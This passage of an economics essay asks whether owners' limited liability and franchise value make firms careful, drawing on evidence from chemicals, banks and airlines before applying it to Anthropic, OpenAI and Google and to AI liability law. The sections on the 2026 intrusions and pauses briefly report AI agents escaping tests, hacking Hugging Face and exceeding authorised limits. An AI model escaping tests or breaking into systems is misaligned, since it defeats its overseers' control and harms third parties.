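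A more recent study of chemical companies found that each added layer of companies between parent and plant was associated with a 39 per cent increase in toxic emissions, according to the Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries*. This is far larger than the Bestfoods estimate, but part of the association could run the other way, because a company with an unusually dirty plant has the most reason to put another company between itself and that plant. The Bestfoods estimate is better evidence of the effect of liability protection, because the Court changed that protection without regard to how much any one plant polluted.

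### Bankers whose own money was at risk

Until the 1930s, many American bank shareholders faced double liability. If their bank failed, they could lose their investment and also owe its creditors an additional amount, usually up to the face value of their shares. Someone holding shares with a face value of $1,000 might therefore have to pay another $1,000.

Only some states imposed double liability on the banks they chartered. In a 1998 paper, Benjamin Esty compared banks under stricter and looser liability rules from 1900 to 1915. Banks whose shareholders faced more liability had less volatile shares and held a smaller proportion of risky assets. They were also less likely to move into risky assets as their net worth fell. That last result is directly relevant to gambling for resurrection, because shareholders of a nearly worthless bank still have something to lose under double liability.

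Richard Grossman (2001) found a similar difference between states in normal times, but no benefit from extra liability in periods of widespread financial distress. One possible explanation is that shareholders lost so much in a crisis that they could not have paid the extra liability, so it no longer deterred them from taking risks. Another is that a general panic brought down cautious and reckless banks alike. Felipe Aldunate and co-authors later compared similar banks in neighbouring states during the Great Depression and found fewer in distress where shareholders faced extra liability, which makes it harder to say whether such liability helps in a crisis.

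All these comparisons are hard to interpret because state legislatures chose their liability rules, and a state that chose double liability may also have had stricter supervisors or more cautious bankers. The rule may also have attracted shareholders who had inspected the bank or knew its managers.

Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran found a way round this problem by studying marriages. In nineteenth-century New England, a banker's creditors could at first take property that his wife had brought to the marriage, because the law treated it as his. States then passed laws protecting wives' property, but only for couples who married after the change. Two bankers with the same job, in the same town and with the same family fortune could therefore stand to lose different amounts of it if their bank failed, depending on when they had married.

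Koudijs and his colleagues studied banks operating between 1867 and 1880. Those whose managers had married under the new laws borrowed more relative to their capital, broke lending rules more often and were more likely to keep renewing loans to borrowers who could not repay. During the long depression that began in 1873, these banks lost more capital and deposits. The effect was strongest among bankers with wives from wealthy families, where the law protected the most money. Bankers who married later were probably younger, and youth might explain some of the risk-taking, but age alone does not account for that pattern.

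This is unusually clean evidence that personal liability affects how managers run a firm. It concerns managers who knew their borrowers and could see the risks they were taking. A shareholder who owned a thousandth of a large company would have had the same kind of liability but much less ability to act on it.

### Whether valuable banks were safer

Evidence on franchise value is harder to find because researchers cannot randomly assign future profits to firms. Keeley tested his explanation of the banking troubles of the 1980s on 85 large American bank holding companies, using data from 1970 to 1986. He measured franchise value by comparing the market value of a bank's assets, which includes investors' expectations of future profits, with the assets' book value. According to *Sources of Bank Charter Values*, competition was visibly growing in the 1960s and may have eroded franchise values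 in the 1970s and into the 1980s.

Keeley found that banks with higher market-to-book ratios had more capital, measured at market value, relative to their assets. They also paid less interest on large certificates of deposit. These certificates exceeded the insurance limit, so holders could lose money if a bank failed, and a lower rate suggests that they considered the bank safer.

Both results fit the theory, but both could appear even if no banker had changed his behaviour. For example, a bank with assets that have a book value of $100 million, deposits of $94 million and shares worth $6 million has a market-to-book ratio of 1.00 and capital of 6 per cent at market value. If investors become more hopeful and its shares rise to $10 million, the ratio rises to 1.04 and capital to 9.6 per cent (10/104), even though the bank has made no decision. Its uninsured depositors are also safer, because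 a bank with valuable shares can sell more of them if it gets into trouble, so they should accept a lower interest rate.

Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan found in 1996 that American banks with more franchise value held more capital and took less risk in their portfolios, mainly by spreading their lending more widely. Bank managers choose how to spread loans, so this is better evidence of prudence than a share price. But good managers may produce both profits and a well-spread loan book. If so, giving a badly run bank a local monopoly would raise its franchise value without making it safer.

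Some studies have found the opposite of what Keeley's account predicts. American states gradually removed limits on where banks could open branches, which exposed local banks to new rivals. Jith Jayaratne and Philip Strahan found that loan losses fell afterwards. Competition seems to have moved business to better-run banks, and this outweighed any loss of caution. John Boyd, Gianni De Nicoló and Abu Jalal reported in 2006 that banks in more concentrated markets were closer to failure, in the United States and in a large international sample. One possible reason is that a bank with little competition charges higher interest, and borrowers who owe more have a stronger motive to take risks with the money.

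These results make it unsafe to assume that protecting an industry's profits will make it careful. They do not refute the condition for prudence, because a concentrated market is not the same as a valuable franchise, and competition changes who runs the banks as well as what they have to lose. No study of franchise value is comparable to those on Bestfoods or the New England marriages, in which an outside event changed only the owners' exposure. The evidence that owners take advantage of a limit on their losses is therefore stronger than the evidence that future profits restrain them.

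### Airlines and their profits

An airline has a valuable business to protect, and a crash can frighten away its customers. Nancy Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that lower profitability was associated with higher rates of accidents and less serious incidents, particularly among the smaller ones.

Low profits could affect safety in more than one way. An airline short of cash may put off maintenance or keep old equipment longer, as the firms with low cash flow in the studies of spills and permit violations seem to have done. An airline that expects little future profit also has less to lose from a crash. Rose's comparison does not separate these explanations, and bad management could again cause both the losses and the accidents. Fatal crashes were rare even then, so estimates for any one airline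 are based on very few events. Counting less serious incidents helps, although an airline that reports them honestly may look more dangerous than one that hides them.

Airlines also have strong reasons to be careful. The people at greatest risk are customers, who can choose another carrier if they hear of an accident, and pilots share the danger. If weak finances reduce safety even here, they could matter more where the victims are strangers to the firm. But the federal government inspects airlines closely, and many dangerous industries have no such inspector, so the estimates for airlines may be too high or too low for other industries.

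### What carries over to a new technology

In studies of liability across very different industries, owners and managers fairly consistently took less care or more risk when they had less to lose, at least when they faced hazards they already understood. There is less reason to expect effects of the same size elsewhere. A 5 to 9 per cent rise in ground pollution reflects what landfill and pollution equipment cost in America in the late 1990s, so it can't be used to estimate how much a software or biotechnology company would save on testing.

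Whether a company is solvent enough to pay for the harm it causes also depends on the size of the harm. Strong subsidiaries expected to pay for their own clean-ups, so they did not respond to Bestfoods. A company worth $900 billion would count as strong by any credit score, but it could no more pay for a $5 trillion catastrophe than the weak subsidiaries could pay for their clean-ups. The Bestfoods results therefore suggest that its owners would respond to legal protection too.

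That inference assumes they think about the catastrophe at all. Among the listed parents in the Bestfoods study, the increase in pollution came from those already disclosing a clean-up or other environmental liabilities. Akey and Appel interpret this as a sign of financial pressure, since such firms are closer to default. Managers who had already faced the cost of one clean-up may also have understood better than others how much the ruling would save them. No developers of a new technology have yet had to pay for its worst accident, so their managers may give little thought to a change in who would be liable.

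Banks are a doubtful guide to technology companies for other reasons too. Most bank depositors had insurance, whereas a technology company's investors have no such guarantee and may look more closely at its risks. Banks also fail often enough for their owners to know that failure means losing the charter, but the owners of a new kind of company have to guess whether an accident would end their business or only interrupt it. If these owners expect to keep most of the business's value after an accident, evidence that bankers protect their charters is a poor basis for predicting how they will behave.

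Economists could measure the harm from wells and factories because it is moderate and happens often. Boomhower had records from more than 8,000 producers. A very rare catastrophe would leave no such record, even if a change in the law had made it much more likely. Suppose that ten firms each face a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe a year, and that weaker liability doubles it to 0.2 per cent. Over twenty years, the chance of no catastrophe would be 82 per cent under the stricter rule and 67 per cent under the weaker one. A clean record would be the most likely outcome under either rule, so a researcher comparing them would usually find no effect.

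Smaller failures might serve as a substitute, as rule violations did in Texas. This works only if the precautions that prevent small failures also prevent large ones. A firm could fix every fault its customers complain about and still neglect a containment system it has never needed.

The improvement in Texas also depended on larger firms being available to take over production from small ones. The firms that took over already had better records and enough money to pay for damage. If only a handful of companies can build a new technology, and none of them could pay for the worst harm it might do, a rule that drives out the weakest would still leave the work with judgment-proof firms.

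## What AI developers have to lose

Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, published the prospectus for its share offering on 26 October 2026 and listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange on 19 November. The prospectus and the share price make it possible to roughly estimate A and F for a frontier AI developer, a company that builds the most capable general-purpose models. Anthropic warns investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

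### The money Anthropic could pay with

Anthropic had $131.8 billion of cash and short-term investments on 30 September, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), which draws on the amended prospectus of 2 November. The offering raised $81.3 billion, of which about $79.4 billion went to the company and the rest to founders who sold shares, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports. A private sale of shares to its suppliers brought in another $26 billion. If Anthropic's other spending and income since September roughly cancelled out, it had about $237 billion after the listing.

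UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*, a summary of reporting by Fortune, gives a larger figure for the company's September funds, $146.6 billion. This figure includes bank credit lines, which do not belong in A because they are a right to borrow that lenders might withdraw after a disaster.

Against this money stand enormous promises to buy computing power. Reports of the total vary because they describe different things:

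| Total reported | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $518 billion | Expected spending with six partners over a decade, from an earlier confidential draft |
| $807 billion | A MarketWatch estimate that mixes firm commitments with possible spending |
| $895.4 billion | Purchases and leases in the amended prospectus, of which $69.8 billion falls due within 12 months |
| $900.9 billion | Purchase commitments and leases, apparently from a later version of the prospectus |

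The lowest figure comes from Reuters, in CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. Anthropic redacted the total in its October prospectus, as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* explains, so journalists had to add up the contracts. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* gives the highest figure and assumes a share price of $74, the midpoint of a range that Anthropic set only on 10 November.

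Anthropic is not insolvent, even though its $895 billion in commitments far exceeds the $237 billion, because most of the commitments are for computing power that it has yet to receive and expects to use to earn revenue. The commitments would reduce what victims collect only if the company failed. American bankruptcy law lets a failed company break such contracts, and each supplier then has an unsecured claim for its loss, alongside the accident victims. Suppose the victims are owed $1,000 billion, and the suppliers still claim $300 billion after finding other customers for most of the capacity. Everyone then gets about 18 cents on the dollar, and the victims receive $182 billion instead of the full $237 billion. The victims could not take the leased chips, because those belong to the leasing companies.

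The contracts also make it expensive to slow down. About 80 per cent of the $518 billion in the earlier draft was payable whether or not Anthropic used the capacity. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that the five largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once all the capacity is delivered. Revenue in the third quarter was about $17 billion, an annual rate of $68 billion. Anthropic must therefore keep growing to pay its bills, and a firm in that position may come to fear low profits more than accidents.

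But a pause in training would cost less than the contracts suggest. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least two-thirds of the computing Anthropic paid for in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. The company says its customers wanted more than it could supply, so it could sell them some of the capacity that a pause left idle.

### What its owners could lose

Anthropic was worth about $1.3 trillion at the close of its first day of trading, counting only existing shares, or $1.8 trillion on a fully diluted basis, according to The Paypers. The diluted figure also counts shares the company may have to issue later, such as those promised to employees. At the offer price of $83, the two figures were $1.1 trillion and $1.5 trillion. The headline value of $2 trillion was based on the opening price of $111.50, but the shares closed below that price.

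The diluted value is the better measure because employees would also lose their unissued shares in a disaster. It slightly overstates the owners' stake, since Mint reports that just under 5 per cent of the diluted shares belong to Anthropic's public-benefit subsidiary. A buyer of the shares pays for A and F together, so subtracting the $237 billion leaves roughly $1.6 trillion for F. This estimate ignores the company's other debts and property, and a share price can change a lot in a week.

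Suppose a shortcut adds 0.1 percentage points to the probability of an accident that would take all of this from the owners. They would refuse the shortcut if it gained them less than $1.8 billion. If the accident did $5 trillion of harm, as in the earlier example, society would refuse the shortcut if it gained less than $5 billion. Anthropic's owners thus have more reason to be careful than the owners of almost any company in history, but still only about a third as much as they would need to refuse every shortcut that society would refuse.

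With $237 billion, Anthropic is well capitalised by ordinary standards and could pay in full for an accident that did $100 billion of harm. But the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that COVID-19 would cost the United States about $16 trillion, counting lost lives and health. If someone used an AI model to start a pandemic on that scale, Anthropic's money would cover about 1.5% of the harm. Insurance might not cover the rest, since the company warns in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity.

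Trout reached much the same view of frontier AI in 2025, before the listing. He finds that outside pressure could make developers considerably safer, because the worst harms exceed what they could pay and because they are competing for market share. Anthropic's new money changes this for accidents costing tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars, but hardly at all for the catastrophes that most concern him.

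### Founders with most of the votes

Anthropic's seven founders own about 10 per cent of the company, a stake worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). They also hold a special share with 50.1 per cent of the vote on most matters. Mint reports that they keep this vote until they have sold or given away 98 per cent of the stock they held at the listing, and that they have made non-binding pledges to give away 80 per cent.

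The size of a founder's stake matters when the founder gets something from a shortcut that other shareholders do not, such as fame for launching first. Without such a private benefit, an owner with 2 per cent of a company receives 2 per cent of the gain and bears 2 per cent of the loss, so the shortcut is worth taking under the same conditions as for someone who owns the whole company. With an average stake of about $21 billion, a founder who adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk of losing everything gives up $21 million on average. After the founder gives away 80 per cent of the stock, the same risk costs about $4 million, and at the 98 per cent limit it costs less than half a million, which a fairly modest private benefit could outweigh.

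A founder who cares about safety for its own sake gives up less personal wealth by delaying a product if he has already given most of his shares away, and outside shareholders cannot outvote him and his co-founders.

Other investors can sell their shares sooner than the founders. The Tech Portal reports that most existing shareholders must wait up to 180 days to sell and the founders up to 365, although holders can sell about 3.6 billion shares earlier. Once they can sell, they have little reason to worry about dangers that buyers cannot yet see.

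Anthropic's governance rules also give some power to people with no shares. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company's profits, elects four of the seven directors. According to a close reading of the prospectus in the newsletter thezvi, this probably won't restrain the founders, because they and the employees together can overrule the trust. The newsletter also describes the trustees as a sound governance body rather than one focused particularly on AI safety.

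Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that requires directors to weigh other interests against those of shareholders. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) quotes the company's public benefit as "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". Under the Delaware Code, only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue to enforce this requirement, and directors owe no duty to members of the public who would have benefited. The status therefore protects directors who sacrifice profit for safety, but it does little to compel reluctant directors to do so, and it adds nothing to what an accident victim can claim.

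### OpenAI, Google and small developers

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has not listed its shares, but The Paypers reports that the company was seeking new investment at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had told investors its revenue was running at $50 billion a year. A private valuation is weaker evidence than a market price because the company negotiates it with a few investors who want to buy, often on special terms. If the reported figure is roughly right, OpenAI's owners have about as much to lose as Anthropic's.

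The following table applies the condition for prudence to a shortcut that raises the risk of the $5 trillion accident by 0.1 percentage points. Society would refuse the shortcut if it gained less than $5 billion. The start-up in the table is invented.

| Developer | What the accident takes | Owners lose | Owners refuse gains below | Share of society's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Everything | $1,800 billion | $1.8 billion | 36% |
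| Anthropic | A fifth of F, with no damages to pay | $313 billion | $0.31 billion | 6% |
| OpenAI | Everything | $1,250 billion | $1.25 billion | 25% |
| Start-up | Everything | $50 million | $50,000 | 0.001% |

A laboratory inside a large group may have much more at stake. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had revenue of more than $400 billion in 2025, most of it from advertising, and an AI disaster could damage the advertising business too. Suppose a group has an AI business worth $1 trillion and other businesses worth $3 trillion. If an accident would wipe out the whole group, the owners would refuse the shortcut for any gain below $4 billion. If the AI business were a separate subsidiary, and neither courts nor customers held the rest of the group responsible, they would refuse it only for gains below $1 billion. Google's owners' preferred level of care at its laboratory therefore depends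 on whether the damage would spread to the rest of the group.

Google also stands to lose if Anthropic has an accident. The Tech Portal puts Google's stake in Anthropic at more than $100 billion, and Anthropic has promised to spend at least $111 billion on Google's computing services. These ties weaken the rivalry between the two companies. But Google's Anthropic shares carry no votes, so it can't use them to insist that Anthropic take more care.

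Small developers have far less to protect, and some of them release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Most users pay the developer nothing, so F can stay small while the model spreads widely, and the developer cannot recall the copies if someone discovers a danger. If only a company with hundreds of billions of dollars can build a model that could cause a catastrophe, the start-up in the table never faces the choice. But if open models follow the leaders a year or so behind, the owners with the least to lose will eventually have the same power to do harm.

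### The 2026 intrusions and what investors made of them

The table shows how much depends on the share of F that an accident would destroy. In July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) from OpenAI escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that investigators at Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions over five days. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta also found that their systems had broken into places they should not have.

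None of this seems to have reduced the developers' value much. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI was seeking a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. Even the lower figure of $1.25 trillion would be a large increase. Anthropic's value probably also rose during the quarter in which it disclosed its own intrusions. The company records a charge when its convertible notes, loans that investors can exchange for shares, rise in value along with the company. These and similar charges came to $72.4 billion in the first half of the year and $94.3 billion by the end of September.

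Investors became less optimistic about Anthropic in the autumn. The Paypers reports that prospective buyers valued it at up to $2 trillion in early October, then at $1.4 to $1.5 trillion after a company briefing on its finances, and lower still after technology shares fell sharply on 5 November. The article does not mention the intrusions as a reason.

Accidents could still reduce F. The Hugging Face intruders reached only five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the tests they were trying to pass, so investors were judging a near-miss. Demand for AI was also growing so fast that it could have hidden a loss. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was roughly 13 times what it had been a year earlier, and the company would look just as successful if the intrusions had kept that multiple from reaching 14.

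Rivals' similar failures may also have protected the developers. A customer who leaves one developer over a rogue agent has to find another without the same problem. In a reply quoted by KPBS, OpenAI said that a lawsuit over the intrusions singles the company out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". If customers agree, a developer that has an accident will lose few of them. Government restrictions on the whole industry would threaten F more. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that technology shares sank after the American midterm elections because investors expected the new Congress to impose such restrictions.

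OpenAI did suffer one visible setback, a delay to the stock market listing it had planned for 2026. WGCU reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the listing after the Hugging Face incident, probably until the following year. The delay kept OpenAI's owners from selling their shares on the public market, which left them exposed for longer to the consequences of whatever its agents did next.

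### Pauses as evidence of prudence

If franchise value makes owners careful, valuable developers should give up some profit when they learn of a new danger. OpenAI and Anthropic both did. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a two-week pause in part of its training after the Hugging Face intrusion, and a longer hold on its largest planned run. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. After another agent escaped on 20 September, OpenAI announced a wider pause covering its most capable models. Reuters then reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

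Self-interest could explain all of these decisions. Suppose a pause cost OpenAI $2 billion. With $1.25 trillion to lose, its owners would gain from the pause if it lowered the chance of losing everything by more than 0.16 percentage points.

But one would expect the same decisions from people who care about safety regardless of money, and both companies say they were founded for a public purpose. One would also expect them from companies trying to head off regulation, and state and federal officials were investigating both companies at the time. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra may have been ordinary quality control, because an agent that exceeds its instructions causes problems for the customer who bought it, which would worry a company even if outsiders' losses didn't matter to its owners.

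The companies also did not behave like owners who would refuse every serious risk. OpenAI said that it used a research model with reduced safeguards in its July tests. California alleges that in the September episode, the company detected the escape within minutes but let the training run continue for another two hours before staff stepped in. OpenAI may simply have misjudged the added risk.

Anthropic's statements about whether it will slow down are inconsistent. On the day of the listing its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to pace the training and release of its systems for "as long as is necessary" to be confident that they are safe. Thezvi takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow the frontier alone, and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to speed up the development of better AI. The prospectus may be the better guide because investors can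 sue over misleading statements in it, although companies also list every risk their lawyers can identify in such documents. If the prospectus is right, a pause lowers the company's chance of keeping its franchise, as in the earlier race condition, and a large F no longer clearly favours prudence.

With a handful of companies and a few months of pauses, nobody can yet make the kind of comparison that the Bestfoods ruling allowed.

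### What American courts would make them pay

Owners can lose F to liability even if every customer stays, but only if the victims win. In the United States, accident law comes mostly from the states. To win a negligence claim, a victim must prove that the developer owed her a duty of care, that it was careless, and that its carelessness caused a harm the law compensates. Courts have little experience judging what counts as reasonable care in training an AI model. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, known as SB 53, may help courts by requiring large developers to publish their safety procedures. A developer that ignored its own published procedure would find it hard to argue that it had been careful. The Act's own penalties are at most $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a company worth $1 trillion.

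Product liability lets people harmed by a defective product, including bystanders, sue its maker. Liability is often strict, though in many states a victim who blames the design must show that a safer one was feasible, which comes close to proving negligence. Courts have disagreed about whether software is a product at all. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against Character Technologies over the design of its chatbot app, in a case about a teenager's suicide. The Hugging Face intrusion would be harder to fit into this law because it happened during internal testing, and the research model that mainly caused it had not yet been sold. The worst harm a developer causes could likewise come from a system it never sold.

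Causation is likely to be hard to prove when someone misuses a model. A victim must usually show that the harm would probably not have happened without the defendant's fault. Suppose that an attempted biological attack would succeed 2 per cent of the time without an AI model and 3 per cent of the time with one. The model raises the risk by half, but two of every three successful attacks would have succeeded without it, so the chance that it made the difference in any one of them is only a third. A court that requires more than 50 per cent would award the victims nothing. On this reasoning, a developer pays only if its model more than doubles the risk.

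A developer could also argue that the terrorists' deliberate crime breaks the link between its own earlier carelessness and the harm. Courts sometimes accept this argument, but less readily when the crime was foreseeable. Anthropic's prospectus lists weapons development and cyberattacks among the possible misuses of its models, so the company would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen them. When an AI agent acts on its own, the developer might try to blame the agent, but a California law in force since January 2026, AB 316, stops defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

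Even a victim who proves all this may not recover the full loss. In many states, a business that loses money without injury or damage to its property usually can't sue a stranger for negligence. If an AI-assisted attack shut down a power grid and caused $100 billion of harm, including $90 billion in lost trade, the developer might owe only the remaining $10 billion.

All these obstacles give the owners less reason to be careful, before the limit on their wealth has any effect. Suppose the victims of the $5 trillion catastrophe have a one in four chance of making Anthropic pay. If the victims win, the owners lose $1,800 billion. If the victims lose, the owners still lose a fifth of F, or $313 billion, because customers leave. The owners' average loss is then about $685 billion, so they refuse the shortcut only if it would gain them less than $0.69 billion, compared with $1.8 billion if the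 victims were certain to win.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, claiming that the company created a public nuisance and competed unfairly, partly by misleading people about how unsafe its products were. KPBS reports that the state alleges OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, although IBTimes UK notes that this does not mean 80 successful attacks and that no court has yet tested the claims. The state wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If a court counted 80 violations, the two entities would owe $400,000 in total. California courts have sometimes counted a violation for every person misled, and on that basis each entity would owe $25 billion if 10 million users were misled. The state also wants an injunction, which could matter more to OpenAI's owners than the penalties if it restricted how the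 company trains its models.

In *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, Moran (2026) reports that a separate lawsuit by advocacy groups accuses Anthropic and other developers of knowingly building models capable of catastrophic harm. Such a case must overcome the usual rule that courts award damages only for an injury, because there is nothing to compensate when a risk has not yet harmed anyone.

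### Europe's new rules for defective software

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive removes several of these obstacles. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive still covers earlier ones. Liability is strict. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect or its link to the harm, a court can presume either one once the victim shows that it is likely. The developer can rebut the presumption. The maker of a defective product owes no less if a third party contributed to the harm, for example a hacker who exploited a security flaw.

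The directive also drops a provision of the 1985 law that let countries cap a producer's total liability for identical defective items at €70 million or more. If a developer's model failed everywhere at once, such a cap could have limited what the developer had to pay far more than its own wealth would.

The directive leaves large gaps. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property that they do not use solely for work, and the loss of non-professional data. Hugging Face could not have claimed, because it is a company and because OpenAI had not put the model on the market. Developers of free and open-source software are exempt if they supply it outside a commercial activity, though a company that builds such software into its own product is liable for that product's defects. A developer can also defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect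 with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the country has removed that defence.

The European Commission proposed a companion AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. It would have helped victims, including businesses, who sued under national negligence rules. If a developer had breached a relevant duty of care, courts could have presumed that the breach caused the AI system's harmful output. Without the directive, each country's ordinary rules of proof apply to those claims.

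### Bills that change the odds of paying

California's SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, originally offered developers much stronger protection. Under the first version, if someone sued over injury or property damage, a developer whose model had a certificate from an approved private body would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. The legislature later dropped this presumption, as the successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. By June 2026 the bill said only that failing to meet a published standard would not create liability by itself, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026).

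The law as signed creates a voluntary system of approved auditors. If a developer is sued over harm from a model, its audit "is relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, as quoted in Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Mondaq finds the meaning unclear but expects courts to count an audit in the developer's favour. An audit could also count against the developer if it was critical and the developer released the model anyway. The effect is some way off because the state has until May 2027 to publish the requirements for becoming an approved auditor.

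The difference between the two versions matters most for a valuable firm. If the presumption had lowered the victims' chance of winning from one in four to one in ten, Anthropic's owners would have expected to lose about $460 billion in the catastrophe instead of $685 billion. Society could still have gained if the certificate required precautions that prevented enough accidents. A certificate that was easy to get would only have reduced the amount that owners stood to lose by being careless.

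Two bills introduced in Congress in 2025 would change AI developers' liability in opposite ways. The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products and let victims sue developers in federal court over defective designs and inadequate warnings. The RISE Act, from Senator Cynthia Lummis, would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their systems, provided the developers publish technical information about those systems. Neither bill would require developers to show that they could pay damages.

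## Making shareholders, parent companies and lenders pay

A victim who wins her case against an AI developer or a chemical company can collect no more than the company has. The law could let her collect the rest from others, such as its shareholders, parent company or lenders. Any such rule gives more people a reason to prevent accidents, but also a reason to arrange their affairs to avoid paying.

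### Shareholders who owe in proportion

In their 1991 article, Hansmann and Kraakman proposed that shareholders should owe accident victims whatever the company cannot pay, each in proportion to the shares they hold. Lenders and suppliers would have no such claim against shareholders. If the plant with $20 million of property does $100 million of harm, $80 million is left unpaid. A holder of 1 per cent of the shares would owe $800,000 of that, however rich or poor the other shareholders were.

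Partners in an ordinary partnership face the harsher rule of joint and several liability, which lets victims collect the whole debt from any one of them. Under that rule, a shareholder who owned 1 per cent of the plant would have to pay the full $80 million if the other owners had no money, so victims would pursue the richest shareholder. Under proportional liability, each shareholder's risk depends only on her own holding, so she has no need to monitor the others' wealth. LoPucki, who prefers a different rule, accepts that proportional liability answered the worries about diversification and monitoring. Its drawback is that victims don't receive the share owed by anyone who can't pay.

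Proportional liability would change the plant owners' decision about the safety tests, even if they had no future profits to lose. With limited liability, they skip the tests to gain $1 million, because the extra risk costs them only $0.4 million on average. If all the shareholders could pay, that risk would cost them 0.02 × $100 million = $2 million, the same as it costs society. They would still run the tests if shareholders who could pay held more than 37.5 per cent of the shares, because the owners as a group would then lose more than $50 million in an explosion.

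In a large company, managers decide which dangers to take on. Hansmann and Kraakman expect the share price to fall when a company takes on a danger that its shareholders may have to pay for, and managers to respond as they would to any other fall. This works only if investors can see the danger. If managers had to pay instead, cautious ones would resign or spend too much on safety, while someone with little to lose might take the job for a very high salary.

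Because shares change hands, there must also be a rule for which shareholders are liable. If liability fell on whoever held shares on the day of the judgment, shareholders would sell beforehand to people with no assets. For a disease that asbestos caused over twenty years, liability based on ownership when the harm occurred would cover anyone who had owned a share in that time. Hansmann and Kraakman would impose liability on those who hold shares when victims file their claims, when managers learn that claims are very likely, or when the company dissolves without a successor, whichever comes first. An investor who sold before then would owe nothing, even if she had profited from the dangerous work for years.

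### Whether anyone could collect

From 1849 to 1931, California held shareholders proportionally liable for contract debts as well as accidents, and its industry grew anyway. That suggests the rule is workable, although accidents large enough to bankrupt a big company were rare then.

Investors who might owe more than they invested will demand a higher return. Hansmann and Kraakman consider this desirable, because the price of a dangerous company's shares should reflect the harm it may do. They concede that large holdings in risky companies would become less attractive, leaving fewer investors with enough at stake to watch the managers. They think a diversified investor could bear the burden. In their worst case, a company's unpaid damages are five times its value, and an investor with 5 per cent of a $100,000 portfolio in the company would owe $25,000.

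*The Limited Future of Unlimited Liability* (Grundfest, 1992) argues that, under unlimited liability, shares in dangerous companies would move to investors whom nobody could make pay, while everyone else could use other financial contracts to earn much the same returns without owning the shares. *Do the Capital Markets Compel Limited Liability?* (Hansmann and Kraakman, 1992) responds to the four ways Grundfest thought this could happen.

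Two ways to avoid shareholder liability involve disguising shares as something else. A company could raise most of its money by selling bonds that convert into shares, and leave the few ordinary shares with people who have no other wealth. Or an investment bank could create a fund that owns only one dangerous company's shares, and sell the fund's bonds and options to solvent investors. Hansmann and Kraakman argue that courts could treat these buyers as shareholders when the arrangement has no other plausible purpose. Courts blocked similar schemes when bank shareholders had extra liability.

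The other two concern the limits of enforcement. Small shareholders may owe less than it costs to pursue them, so Hansmann and Kraakman propose that one federal court hear all the claims and charge collection costs to anyone who wrongly refused to pay. This would require an act of Congress. Another critic, Janet Cooper Alexander, had argued that state courts lacked the necessary power over shareholders in other states.

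Foreign shareholders are the hardest case, because their own courts may refuse to enforce an American judgment. For dangerous industries, Hansmann and Kraakman suggest requiring that holders within reach of American courts own at least 60 per cent of the shares, a figure they admit is arbitrary, unless the company buys a great deal of insurance. At the plant, if those holders could all pay, the owners would lose $68 million in an explosion. They would then refuse any shortcut worth less than $1.36 million, whereas society would want them to refuse any worth less than $2 million. Collecting from only some shareholders would therefore still deter much of the excessive risk-taking, at least where the harm is only five times the firm's assets.

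A company could also sell its dangerous business to what Hansmann and Kraakman call a "high roller", someone rich enough to buy it with borrowed money but too poor to pay for an accident. They doubt that many such people exist, and lenders are wary of specialised chemical plants that would be hard to resell. Tankers and hotels are easier to buy with borrowed money. AI chips may be too, since a lender can lease them to someone else, but a high roller would struggle to raise the hundreds of billions of dollars that a leading developer spends.

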